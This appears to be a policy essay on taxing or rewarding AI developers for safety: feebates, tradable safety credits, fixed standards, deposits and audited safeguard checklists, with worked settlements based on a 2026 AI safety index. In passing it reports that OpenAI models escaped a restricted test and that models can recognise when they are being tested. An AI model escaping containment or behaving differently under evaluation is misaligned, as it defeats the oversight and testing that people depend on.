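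Credits can also become scarce. Under Canada's separate rules on the carbon intensity of fuels, the average credit price rose from C$216.65 in the third quarter of 2025 to C$358.18 by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Canada’s Clean Fuel Credit Market And Carbon Dioxide Removal*.

### Credits between carmakers

American refineries traded lead credits from 1982 while cutting the lead in petrol to a tenth of its original level. Wang and colleagues list the scheme as the first large tradable standard, and economists generally consider it a success.

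Carmakers have a similar system. A maker whose fleet beats the standard earns credits for the emissions its cars will avoid over their lifetimes, assuming every car travels the same distance. A fleet of 100,000 cars that emits 20 grams per kilometre less than required earns credits for 400,000 tonnes if each car is assumed to travel 200,000 kilometres. The European Union instead lets makers pool their fleets and meet the target together (Leard and McConnell, 2015, *New Markets for Pollution and Energy Efficiency Credit Trading*), under private contracts between competitors.

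The fine for missing a standard supports the credit price. In July 2025 the US Congress cut the fine under the fuel-economy standards to zero, which removed most of the reason to buy those credits.

### What a safety credit would certify

A credit in Alberta represents a tonne of greenhouse gas, which does the same damage whoever emits it. An AI safety credit would certify that a developer had scored one point better than the benchmark on some volume of business. The two kinds of credit differ in three ways that matter for trade.

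- A point earned on a weak model would cancel a missing point on a far more capable one, unless the regulator also agreed on a weight for capability.
- A firm could save credits from a cautious year and use them in a careless one. For CO2 the timing hardly matters. A safeguard on last year's model does nothing about the risk from this year's.
- The average can meet the benchmark while one developer has almost no safeguards, and misuse would shift to its models.

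Making credits expire every year would solve the second problem but make their price unstable. A small surplus would push the price towards zero, and a small shortage would push it towards the penalty, because nobody could save credits for later.

### Nine developers in a credit market

The July 2026 AI Safety Index scores nine companies, and these scores can show how such a market might look. One credit is one index point above the benchmark on $1 billion of revenue. Press reports suggest revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. The other revenue figures are guesses of $30 billion for Google DeepMind and $2.5 billion for each of the remaining six companies.

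| Benchmark (index score) | Sellers | Buyers | Credits for sale | Credits needed | Anthropic's share of credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 3 | 6 | 63 | 19 | 68% |
| 2.24 | 2 | 7 | 30 | 29 | 91% |
| 2.40 | 1 | 8 | 17 | 45 | 100% |

At a benchmark of 2.00, six of the nine companies would fall short, but there would still be more than three credits for every one needed, because the best scorers also have the largest sales. The credit price would collapse, as Alberta's did. At 2.40, most buyers could not find credits at any price and would pay the penalty, so the scheme would work like a plain fee on missing the benchmark. The market balances only in a narrow band around 2.24, and the index isn't precise enough to locate that band.

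Revenue growth could also unbalance the market. If Anthropic's revenue rose by half while every score stayed the same, it would earn another 14 credits at a benchmark of 2.24. A balanced market would then have a surplus of credits, even though no developer had become safer.

Even in the balanced case, Anthropic would hold nine credits in ten. It could ask for any price up to the penalty, or refuse to sell to a rival it wanted to weaken. Rubin, Leiby and Greene (2009), in *Tradable Fuel Economy Credits*, modelled market power among American carmakers and found that it reduced the savings from trading only modestly. That is somewhat reassuring, but no carmaker held close to nine-tenths of the credits. A feebate avoids the problem of market power because every developer pays or receives the published rate.

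### Where trading would do better than a levy

Trading suits a regulator that knows what average performance it wants but can't predict the price that would produce it. It never leaves the state with a deficit, and it may pass a legislature that rejects anything resembling a tax. Holland and colleagues count this political appeal among the advantages of fuel standards. Trading works best among many firms whose costs differ widely, such as Chinese power stations. There are few frontier AI developers, and the regulator would be less sure of the right benchmark than of a tolerable price, so a levy with a published rate seems better for them.

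A regulator that still wanted trading could limit the credit price at both ends. A penalty sets the maximum. For the minimum, Wang and colleagues propose that firms hand their credits to an auction with a reserve price and receive the proceeds. If bidders don't want all the credits at that price, some stay unsold, and the average ends up better than the benchmark. In 2021 they knew of no tradable standard with such a minimum. If the minimum and maximum were equal, the scheme would be a feebate. With nine developers, the two would have to be close together, or the largest credit holder would set the price between them.

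## Ranking developers or limiting the total risk

A levy with its pivot at the group average pays developers for being safer than the average. But the public cares about the total risk, which can rise even if the same developers remain the safest. There are still good arguments for relative payments.

### The case for comparing firms

If the pivot is set at the group average, the regulator needs only a score for each developer and a levy rate. It doesn't have to estimate the total damage AI might do or decide what score is safe enough, and even a rate that is too low gives every developer an incentive to improve its score.

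Comparing firms also filters out luck that affects them all. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) argues that a regulated monopoly has little incentive to reduce its costs, and proposes basing the price each firm receives on the costs of identical firms. A firm that cuts its own costs then keeps the saving, while a rise in wages that hits all the firms raises the price for all of them. In his model, each firm cuts costs by the socially efficient amount. Medicare pays hospitals in a similar way, with a set sum for each type of case.

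A newly published attack that weakened every developer's filters equally would raise all their bills if the pivot were fixed, but would change nobody's payment if the pivot were set at the average.

Supporters also hope that developers will compete to be the safest. Lazear and Rosen (1981) analysed pay by rank, such as promotion to a top job with a large salary, in firms where monitoring effort is costly. They concluded that such contests are often efficient and sometimes better than more familiar ways of paying people. An employer who pays by rank needs to know only who did better, and the published AI ratings show the order of the companies more reliably than the gaps between them.

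A levy that returns all its revenue to the industry is easier to pass, because developers that expect rebates have a reason to support it.

Shleifer's result covers firms that are identical or differ in ways the regulator can observe. AI developers differ in their customers and in the capability of their models, and a regulator would see only some of these differences. Filtering out changes that affect every firm also makes more sense for costs than for danger. If a new attack makes every model riskier, the public would want developers to restrict access until they have fixed the problem, but a levy that ignores the shared increase in risk gives them no reason to.

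### Rebates for the best of an unsafe group

On existential safety, the July 2026 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three. The Future of Life Institute's summary makes the grades sound better than they are by saying that no company exceeds C-.

The table converts these grades into the index's numbers and applies a levy of $50 million per point, treating the nine companies as equal in size.

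| Company | Score | Pivot at the group average (0.4) | Pivot fixed at a C (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.3 | rebate of $45 million | fee of $35 million |
| OpenAI | 1.3 | rebate of $45 million | fee of $35 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | rebate of $30 million | fee of $50 million |
| Each of the other six | 0 | fee of $20 million | fee of $100 million |
| Left in the fund | | nothing | $720 million |

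Rebates can even grow while scores fall. The average overall score of the eight companies in both recent editions of the index dropped from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.39 in July 2026. Meta's score rose, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell slightly, and the other four fell further. With equal weights and the pivot at the average, Anthropic's rebate would have risen by about 14 percent, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's by about 18 percent. Changes in the panel and the indicators may explain some of the fall in scores, but the rebates would have grown by the same amount if all of it were real.

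A group's risk can also double without changing any payment. Safety scores have no natural unit, so a regulator might well charge by percentage distance from the average, for example $1 million for each percentage point. If three developers of equal size have expected harm of $100 million, $200 million and $300 million a year, the first receives $50 million, the second pays nothing and the third pays $50 million. These payments stay the same if each developer's expected harm doubles.

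| | Careful | Middle | Careless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, year 1 ($ million) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 |
| Expected harm, year 2 ($ million) | 200 | 400 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Levy by percentage distance, both years ($ million) | −50 | 0 | +50 | 0 |
| Plain charge of 10 cents per dollar of harm, year 1 ($ million) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Same charge, year 2 ($ million) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 120 |

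Every developer's risk doubles in year 2, but the careful developer collects the same $50 million. The incentive also weakens, because a developer now has to remove twice as much harm to move one percentage point.

The ordinary feebate formula sets payments by each developer's absolute distance from the average, so a careful developer can earn more after becoming more dangerous. At 10 cents per dollar of expected harm, its rebate rises from $10 million to $20 million when all the risks double. If every developer's expected harm rises by $200 million instead, the total also doubles, but no payment changes.

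Each developer in these examples would still save money by reducing its own risk. But the levy doesn't limit the total risk if something else, such as a rush to release more powerful models, raises the risk at all of them. Dividing refunds by output adds to the problem by rewarding scale. Sweden's total emissions stayed flat while its emissions per unit of output halved, and Holland and colleagues proved that an intensity standard can raise total emissions.

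### A price or a limit

A levy sets a price on risk and lets developers decide how much risk to take. A regulator could set the amount of risk instead. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows that the two approaches are equivalent if the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, because it can then set either the right price or the quantity that price would produce. The choice matters when the regulator is unsure of the costs or benefits.

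Suppose the developers create 140 points of risk between them. Society can cope with up to 100, but beyond that a disaster becomes likely, so the regulator aims for 90. It expects the first point to cost almost nothing to remove and each further point to cost steadily more, reaching $10 million for the 50th. It can charge $10 million a point or limit the total risk to 90 points.

| True cost of removing the 50th point | Risk left under the levy | Spending on safeguards | Risk left under the limit | Spending on safeguards |
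|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 40 | $500 million | 90 | $125 million |
| $10 million | 90 | $250 million | 90 | $250 million |
| $20 million | 115 | $125 million | 90 | $500 million |

If safeguards cost twice as much as expected, the group's total risk still exceeds the danger threshold under the levy. The limit keeps the total at 90 but costs $375 million more. If safeguards are cheap, the levy leads developers to adopt far more of them than needed.

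When costs and damage follow simple curves, Weitzman's comparison comes down to one expression:

advantage of a price over a limit = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of removing the next unit, c is how fast that cost rises as firms remove more, and b is how fast the damage from one more unit rises as risk accumulates. A price does better for CO2, where b is close to zero, and a limit does better near a threshold, where b is very large.

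Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes is inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others. But it is still better than offering a price per flight, which might not attract enough planes.

A limit on total AI risk would need a unit of risk that can be added up across developers, and none exists. The practical substitute is to limit each developer's conduct. In a footnote, Weitzman points out that prices start at a disadvantage where metering is hard but a pass-or-fail check is cheap. It is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Much of AI safety looks more like the mine than like Sweden's chimneys, where emissions can be metered.

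### How the risks combine

Some harms from AI roughly add up. If two companies' chatbots both help with fraud, the total damage is about the sum of what each causes, so halving the damage from either one reduces the total. A levy suits these harms best, because the regulator can estimate the rate from past losses and the main flaw in a refund is that it subsidises use.

The risk from help with biological weapons depends more on the weakest safeguards, because a person who wants that help can choose among models. Suppose four equally capable developers let 2 percent of dangerous requests through and a fifth lets through 20 percent. At $1 million per percentage point, with the pivot at the average rate, the four receive $3.6 million each. If they all halve their rate to 1 percent, their rebates rise to $3.8 million each, but an attacker can go to the fifth developer and still succeed 20 percent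 of the time. The levy rewards a one-point cut equally at any developer, but only cuts at the fifth make the public safer. A minimum standard puts the pressure on that developer.

Trading credits would do even worse. In *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, Williams extends Weitzman's comparison to tradable permits and finds that trading is never the most efficient option when the regulated goods are independent or complements. Goods are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. Safeguards against a weakest-link risk are complements because one developer's filters protect the public more when the other developers' filters also hold.

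The risk of losing control of very capable systems may depend mostly on how fast developers move and on whether each skips precautions because the others do. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that a company may lose ground to its rivals if it alone diverts computing power and money to safety, so all companies cut corners even if they would all prefer to slow down.

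Suppose that skipping two months of testing is worth $500 million in sales to each of two developers, whatever the other does, and that a developer that skips has to pay $300 million to one that doesn't. Each still gains by skipping, so both skip, and neither pays anything even though the scheme has failed completely. A $300 million tax on each developer that skips wouldn't stop them either, but it would raise $600 million. To change the outcome, the payment would have to exceed $500 million, far more than the rates discussed so far.

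Under Friedman's own proposal, if one developer causes a catastrophe that it can't pay for, the others have to cover the rest, in shares that rise with their own riskiness. Each developer then gains when its rivals become safer, so it has a reason to monitor them and to give away tools that reduce risk. Under a group-average levy, by contrast, a developer that gives away such a tool loses its advantage over its rivals.

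The scheme also has limits. Friedman concedes that it works only if courts would find the first developer liable. He would estimate riskiness from computing power, model size and revenue, none of which shows how careful a company is. He also cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, about 90 years of revenue for an industry that earns $180 billion a year.

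### When developers think the risk is small

A different objection applies to corrective taxes in general. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model one developer, a population of users and a regulator that thinks the product is more dangerous than the developer does. The developer can release the product to everyone at once, or first try it on a limited group (beta testing) and then expand the release or withdraw the product.

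Suppose a product would earn $10 billion and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The regulator puts the chance at 2 percent, so it expects $20 billion of harm and would not allow the release. The developer puts the chance at 0.5 percent. If the tax equals the actual damage, the developer expects to pay $5 billion and releases the product.

The tax could instead equal the harm that the regulator expects, due at the time of release. At $20 billion it would stop this release. The difficulty comes earlier, in choosing the size of the trial. In the model, the developer tests on

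μ = κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1/(1 − α))

people, up to a maximum of κ. N is the population and κ is the number of testers that guarantees an answer. Λ is the value of the information divided by the cost of testing on one more person, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, governs how quickly a larger trial becomes more informative. If α is one half, a developer that thinks a trial is twice as worthwhile as the regulator does will test on four times as many people. Optimists do think so, because they expect the trial to go well and count less of the harm it might do.

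A tax could correct for this if the regulator knew what the developer believed. The regulator can't just ask, because a developer could pay less by claiming to be more worried than it is. A single rate for all developers makes some trials too large and others too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule with two stages:

1. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it sets a maximum size for the trial, based on its own beliefs.
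2. After the trial, it allows the full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer more optimistic than the regulator wants a trial larger than the maximum and so runs one of the maximum size.

### What the argument assumes

In the model used by Guerreiro and colleagues, when beliefs are private, a tax goes wrong only at the trial stage, and only because they restrict the comparison to a fixed tax per licence. A tax still leads to the right final release decision, because the regulator sets it at zero for a beneficial product and takes all the revenue from a harmful one. Their appendix describes a tax that works as well as the two-stage rule. It has a sudden jump, which confiscates the revenue of any developer that departs from the right number of users.

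The objection largely doesn't apply to a levy on test scores either. A developer that pays $1 million for each percentage point of its filter failure rate will fix the filters when that costs less, whether or not it believes they prevent any harm.

The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out racing and can't show whether comparing firms helps or hurts.

It assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which is not true if the developer has published the model's weights or a thief has copied them. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which trials have no value and the regulator simply permits or forbids the product, but release is normally irreversible for models with public weights.

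In the model, harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial is safe. But in 2026 OpenAI's AI models escaped from a restricted test without any public release. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside testing at OpenAI finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A rule that takes effect with the first customers would miss that period.

Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so the two-stage rule is optimal by that standard. If the developer is right about the risk, the rule delays or blocks useful products. The rule also depends on the trial giving the regulator accurate information, which is harder with models that recognise when they are being tested.

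Their case against charging after the fact is stronger if a developer can pay no more than its revenue. In the example above, even a developer that agrees with the regulator would then expect a bill of 2 percent of $10 billion, or $200 million, against expected harm of $20 billion. The two-stage rule still works because it doesn't depend on collecting the money.

They accept that prices work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment for damage. These conditions fit everyday harms such as fraud better than they fit catastrophes.

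### Limits that already exist

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses and provides for supervised trials before full release, which Guerreiro and colleagues see as close to their rule. The United States relies more on lawsuits after the damage, but it has also acted directly. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. No levy at a plausible rate would have forced that suspension.

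Companies also set limits in their own safety frameworks, though the thresholds are rarely numerical. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety group, and xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company limit that loosens when rivals loosen theirs has the same flaw as a group-average pivot, since all the companies can lower their standards together.

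### Putting a floor under the levy

The simplest combination is a minimum standard with a levy on top. Sweden has had this since 1992, when it introduced its emission charge and kept its permit limits in force. Suppose no developer may release a model that lets more than 20 percent of dangerous requests through, and developers that meet this standard pay $1 million for each percentage point above 5 percent or receive $1 million for each point below it. A developer at 30 percent can't release its model, one at 12 percent pays $7 million, and one at 3 percent receives $2 million. The standard limits the risk from the least safe developers, while the levy gives those that meet it a reason to keep improving. The standard must apply to every developer whose models are capable enough to matter, or attackers will move to one it doesn't cover.

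The fixed pivot also prevents rebates to developers that are merely better than their peers, since nobody receives money without meeting the standard. But it reduces political support, because with a pivot of C on existential safety, all nine companies would pay and none would have a reason to defend the levy. The government would also have to decide who receives the $720 million surplus. Faivre and Cen suggest that AI taxes can compensate people who bear uneven costs as well as correct behaviour, so the surplus could go to victims of misuse. Returning it to the developers by output would recreate the problem that the fixed pivot was meant to solve.

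A deposit avoids ranking developers. Before a release, a developer might pay $500 million and get back $50 million for each of ten safeguards that an auditor confirms. A developer with eight of them would lose $100 million. This uses the pass-or-fail checks that Weitzman thought easier than metering, and the state holds the money before any accident, so a developer can't avoid the charge by going bankrupt. Splitting the deposit into ten parts limits the damage from one mistaken audit. Returning it in yearly instalments would discourage a developer from switching a safeguard off after the inspection. The deposit would still treat a weak filter and a strong one alike unless the auditor tested how long each one held, and it would be a heavier burden for a new company than for OpenAI.

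Insurance could cover losses that these schemes don't prevent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines a government backstop, in which the state covers catastrophic losses that private insurers won't. A well-designed backstop can work like a Pigouvian tax and raise minimum safety standards, but under a badly designed one, developers take more risk because somebody else will pay. Insurance also depends on courts tracing harm to a particular company, which they often can't do when the harm is spread thinly over many people.

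## Working out payments for AI developers

Nobody appears to have proposed a revenue-neutral levy that ranks AI developers on safety, charges those that rank low and pays the money to those that rank high. Several authors have proposed parts of such a levy: taxes that fall as safety scores rise, prizes for developers that beat a rival, and fees that return to the industry as research funding.

### Proposals for taxes and rebates

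Faivre and Cen survey many possible AI taxes without recommending one. One option is a benchmark-based exemption, under which a firm owes less tax, or none, if its systems do well on set tests of safety, fairness or privacy. The firm never receives a rebate, however well its systems do.

*Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) proposes an income tax on each AI program, which the law would treat as a person separate from its owner. The tax would depend on indices of harm, such as how often the program invents facts or how much copyrighted material went into its training. Avi-Yonah models these indices on ESG ratings, noting that investors stake money on them. But ESG ratings agree only moderately with one another, and investors can choose among them, whereas a developer would have to pay whatever tax the official index implied.

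*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes combining a tax credit for safety research, incentives for people who buy secure AI products, and a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft, the penalties would fund independent safety research and better benchmarks, so the money would not go to rival developers.

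Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues for rewards alone, because American politics currently leaves little room for penalties. He suggests a credit of perhaps 10 percent for customers who use certified AI services, and a public safety leaderboard. He accepts that many safety benchmarks correlate with general ability, but thinks it would be irrational for developers to devise elaborate schemes to present capability research as safety work for a modest credit. However, developers could relabel their research without an elaborate scheme, and they would gain more from doing so if the credit grew.

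The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25 percent credit for security research in its *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025). A developer would qualify only if it spent more than in the previous year and published its findings, with redactions where needed. Compulsory publication would counter the secrecy that a group-average levy encourages. Under the spending condition, a developer that doubled its research budget one year would have to exceed the doubled figure the next year to qualify again.

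*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) is the proposal closest to a ranking. The regulator bars any model below a fixed threshold, then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the better one in each pair a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval. In the paper's experiments, this raised compliance by 20 percent and participation by 15 percent compared with simpler rules. The regulator funds the prizes, so the losers pay only what they spent trying to win.

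The model assumes that the regulator can measure compliance on a single scale and that more spending always increases compliance. If all nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index passed the threshold, Meta would beat five of its eight possible opponents and lose to three, so whether it won a prize would depend on which company it was paired with. If Z.ai were paired with Alibaba Cloud, it would win by 0.01 points and take the whole prize.

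*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes the nearest thing to a refunded charge, a compulsory government insurance scheme for disasters too large for private insurers. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a size threshold, and the fee would rise with the estimated risk. The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

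A developer still has a reason to understate the risk of its own models, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's estimates when setting that developer's fee. Developers could then lower all their fees by agreeing to understate the risks, but each one would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees.

The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic financing, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If five developers each give $1 million, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $25 million, so the fund adds $20 million. If one developer gives the whole $5 million, the fund adds nothing. The formula favours research that many developers want, whereas a group-average levy rewards research that a developer keeps to itself.

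Other proposals would not tie charges to measured safety. Sammet and Wale would tax training according to the amount of data and the size of the model, so a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for the same training run. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) mainly propose a market in computing allowances, but they also suggest a deposit that a developer gets back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period.

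In the economic model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), audits with fines raise safety investment at no cost to the state but reduce the profits from adopting AI, while subsidies raise both investment and profits but need public money. A revenue-neutral levy would use the fines to pay for the subsidies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models changes in the price of computing power and finds that subsidising the more safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably make AI safer if their rivals are nearly as careful. The same may be true of cash rebates, since developers could spend them on computing power.

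### A trial settlement

The nine overall scores in the July 2026 index could illustrate how payments in a ranking scheme would work, though the Future of Life Institute did not make the index for setting payments.

Suppose that each company has AI revenue of $10 billion and that the levy rate is 1 percent of revenue per index point, or $100 million. The scores add up to 11.47, so the group average, which serves as the pivot, is 11.47 / 9 = 1.274. Anthropic's score of 2.66 earns it

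1% × $10 billion × (2.66 − 1.274) = about $139 million

The table gives results in millions of dollars, with rebates positive and fees negative. Each of the last three columns changes one assumption and keeps the scores the same.

| Company | Score | Nine equal companies | DeepSeek leaves | Anthropic and OpenAI each have 40% of revenue | American companies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | +138.6 | +128.5 | +179.1 | +87.6 |
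| OpenAI | 2.28 | +100.6 | +90.5 | +42.3 | +49.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | +73.6 | +63.5 | −3.9 | +22.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | +4.6 | −5.5 | −21.7 | −46.4 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | −39.4 | −49.5 | −33.0 | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | −40.4 | −50.5 | −33.2 | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | −62.4 | −72.5 | −38.9 | −113.4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | −80.4 | – | −43.5 | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | −94.4 | −104.5 | −47.1 | – |
| Pivot | | 1.274 | 1.375 | 2.163 | 1.784 |

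In the first case, transfers total $317 million. If DeepSeek leaves the group, the pivot rises by a tenth of a point, every other company is $10 million worse off, and Meta becomes a payer without changing anything. Anthropic would therefore have a reason to argue that DeepSeek is a frontier developer, though DeepSeek would have a much stronger reason to argue that it isn't.

In the fifth column, the group's total revenue is still $90 billion, but Anthropic and OpenAI each have 40 percent of it and the other seven developers have about $2.6 billion each. The pivot rises to 2.163 because it is weighted by revenue, so Google DeepMind pays even though it still ranks third. Mistral's fee halves in dollars but doubles as a share of its revenue, from 0.9 to 1.8 percent. These figures also leave out the weaker incentive that a developer with 40 percent of the output faces.

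The United States might not be able to collect a levy from companies in China and France. If the levy covered only the five American companies, Meta would owe $46 million and xAI's fees would fund most of the rebates. Avi-Yonah would apply his tax where an AI program's users are, so a country could charge foreign developers for their local business. Each country would then have its own revenue shares and pivot, so a developer could receive a rebate in one country and pay a fee in another for the same model.

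Disclosure also affects payments, and answering a survey costs much less than adding a safeguard. Between the last two editions of the index, Meta started answering the institute's survey and xAI stopped. If the changes in their information-sharing grades came entirely from the survey, answering was worth about $9 million to Meta and not answering cost xAI about $15 million.

### How often errors would change the result

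If the reviewers disagree as much as the earlier calculation assumed, the standard error of an overall score is about 0.13 when each reviewer's errors in the six domains are unrelated. It rises to about 0.31 when a reviewer who is generous in one domain is generous in all of them.

A company's error also moves the pivot slightly, so its distance from a nine-company average has a standard error of 0.13 × √(8/9), or about 0.12, in the optimistic case. With normally distributed errors that are independent between companies, repeated gradings of the same evidence would put companies on the wrong side of the pivot this often:

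| Company | Distance from the pivot | Standard error 0.13 | Standard error 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | +0.05 | 36% | 44% |
| Z.ai | −0.39 | under 1% | 9% |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.40 | under 1% | 8% |
| xAI | −0.62 | under 1% | 2% |
| The other five | more than 0.7 either way | under 1% | under 1% |

Meta is about equally likely to pay a fee or receive a rebate. Either amount would be small, because the schedule is a straight line and Meta is near the pivot. The typical error in a payment is about $12 million in the optimistic case and $29 million in the other, and it is the same for every company. Anthropic could probably tolerate an error of that size on its $139 million rebate, but Alibaba Cloud, with a $40 million fee, would have good grounds for an appeal.

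These errors cover only disagreement among reviewers, not whatever the public documents leave out.

### The same exercise with a checklist

Instead of a rating, auditors could check whether each developer has a fixed set of safeguards. A list of ten might look like this:

1. The company has published a safety framework and follows it.
2. Outside testers examine every new model before release.
3. They also do so before staff use it widely inside the company.
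4. The tests cover biology, cyber-attacks and automated AI research.
5. Filters against help with biological weapons withstand eight hours of expert attack.
6. Nobody can copy model weights without a second person's approval.
7. The company logs all access to the weights.
8. It monitors its agents, including those that its own staff use.
9. A named body can stop a release, and executives can't overrule it.
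10. Staff may report safety problems to the authorities without breaking a contract.

Such a list would distinguish between companies at the top of the index as well as at the bottom. On evidence the Future of Life Institute collected up to June 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral would fail the first item. OpenAI would fail the third and the ninth, because it assessed the risks of internal use only afterwards and its leaders can override its safety group. Google DeepMind might also fail the ninth, because it is unclear which of its bodies can stop a release. xAI would fail the fourth for lack of any data on AI research, and Meta might fail the tenth because it enforces a non-disparagement agreement.

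Suppose the standard is eight safeguards out of ten, and each developer receives 0.2 percent of its revenue for every safeguard above eight and pays 0.2 percent for every one below. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, that is $20 million per safeguard. It would receive $40 million if it had all ten, pay $20 million if it had seven and pay $100 million if it had three. Because the standard is fixed, no other developer's payment would change if DeepSeek left the group or OpenAI's revenue doubled. A fixed standard also avoids paying developers that fall short of it just because others have fewer safeguards.

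However, the fund might not balance. If all nine developers had all ten safeguards, the fund would owe them $360 million and have no income. The regulator could limit rebates to the fees it had collected, but then a developer's rebate would again depend on how badly the others did.

The list would also produce errors. If an auditor misjudges one item in twenty, in either direction, the typical error in a payment is about $14 million, roughly the same as with the index in the optimistic case. The one-in-twenty rate is a guess, because nobody has measured it. At that rate, a developer with exactly eight safeguards would face a fee it didn't owe 31 percent of the time and receive a rebate it hadn't earned 7 percent of the time.

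The checklist makes errors easier to find and correct. A company can't do much about a reviewer's opinion that its governance deserves a D, but it can show a second auditor its access logs. If a second auditor checked every failed item and the regulator counted only confirmed failures, the chance of a wrongful fee would fall from 31 to about 2 percent. The chance of an undeserved rebate would rise from 7 to 18 percent, because either auditor could mistakenly pass a missing safeguard. The regulator would therefore also need to re-check some passes.

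| | Index scores and the group average | Audited list and a fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a payment | $12 million to $29 million | About $14 million, if auditors misjudge one item in twenty |
| What changes the bill of a company that has changed nothing | Rivals' scores, membership, revenue shares, new reviewers | A new version of the list |
| Cost of measuring | Low: a survey and a panel | About $7 million a year |
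| Cheapest way to gain | Publish more and answer the survey | Meet the wording, or narrow what the auditor sees |
| Reward for going beyond the requirements | Some | None |

The cost of the list is based on an assumption that ten people, at $300,000 a year each, spend three months on each developer. This comes to $750,000 per developer and $6.75 million for all nine, about 2 percent of the $317 million that changes hands in the first index settlement. Sweden's agency keeps roughly the same share for administration.

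The eight-hour filter test is the weakest item. A developer whose filters hold for seven hours and fifty minutes ends up $20 million worse off than one whose filters hold for eight hours, and the measured time varies from one team of attackers to another. Paying about $42,000 for each minute that the filters hold, up to eight hours, would remove this jump, but testers' luck would then directly affect the bill.

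### Who could check the inputs

Revenue is the easier half of the formula, because tax authorities already audit it. The difficulty is separating AI revenue from other revenue at companies such as Google and Alibaba. Faivre and Cen suggest counting revenue from whatever a company markets as AI, which would also discourage companies from overstating how much AI their products contain.

Assessing safeguards requires access to the company. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They could cover all nine companies if those companies offer their models in the EU, which makes them the widest existing source of verified information. But the Act provides for evaluations to check compliance and investigate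 serious risks, not to score every developer each year, so using them for a levy would probably require new legislation.

American states could supply auditors through Illinois's SB 315 or two California bills. SB 813 would rely on private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with the state. California's two-year legislative session has ended, so either bill would have to be reintroduced if it had not become law by the end of September 2026. A regulator planning a levy for 2027 should build on any of these measures only if its final text is in force by the end of 2026 and gives auditors access to the safeguards on the regulator's list.

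*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also centres on certification by private bodies. Developers would opt in and receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The government would authorise several competing certifiers, with safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering their standards. A levy would give developers more reason to choose a lenient certifier, because they would save $20 million for each item it let through. The regulator would do better to assign the certifiers itself, as in the Gujarat experiment.

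The way certifiers are paid also affects their incentives. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares paying them a bounty for each unsafe firm they catch with paying them a reward in advance, which the government takes back if it discovers that they missed something. If either payment is $1 million and a good certifier detects 80 percent of violations, the bounty earns it an average of $800,000 when the firms are unsafe and nothing when they are safe. The advance reward earns it $1 million when the firms are safe and $640,000 when they are not, so it has a reason to want safe firms. This requires someone to check for violations the certifier missed.

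Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could see more than visiting auditors. The news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to the idea and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. That covers two of the nine companies. For a levy, the evaluators would also need to use the same list and report to the regulator without the company's approval.

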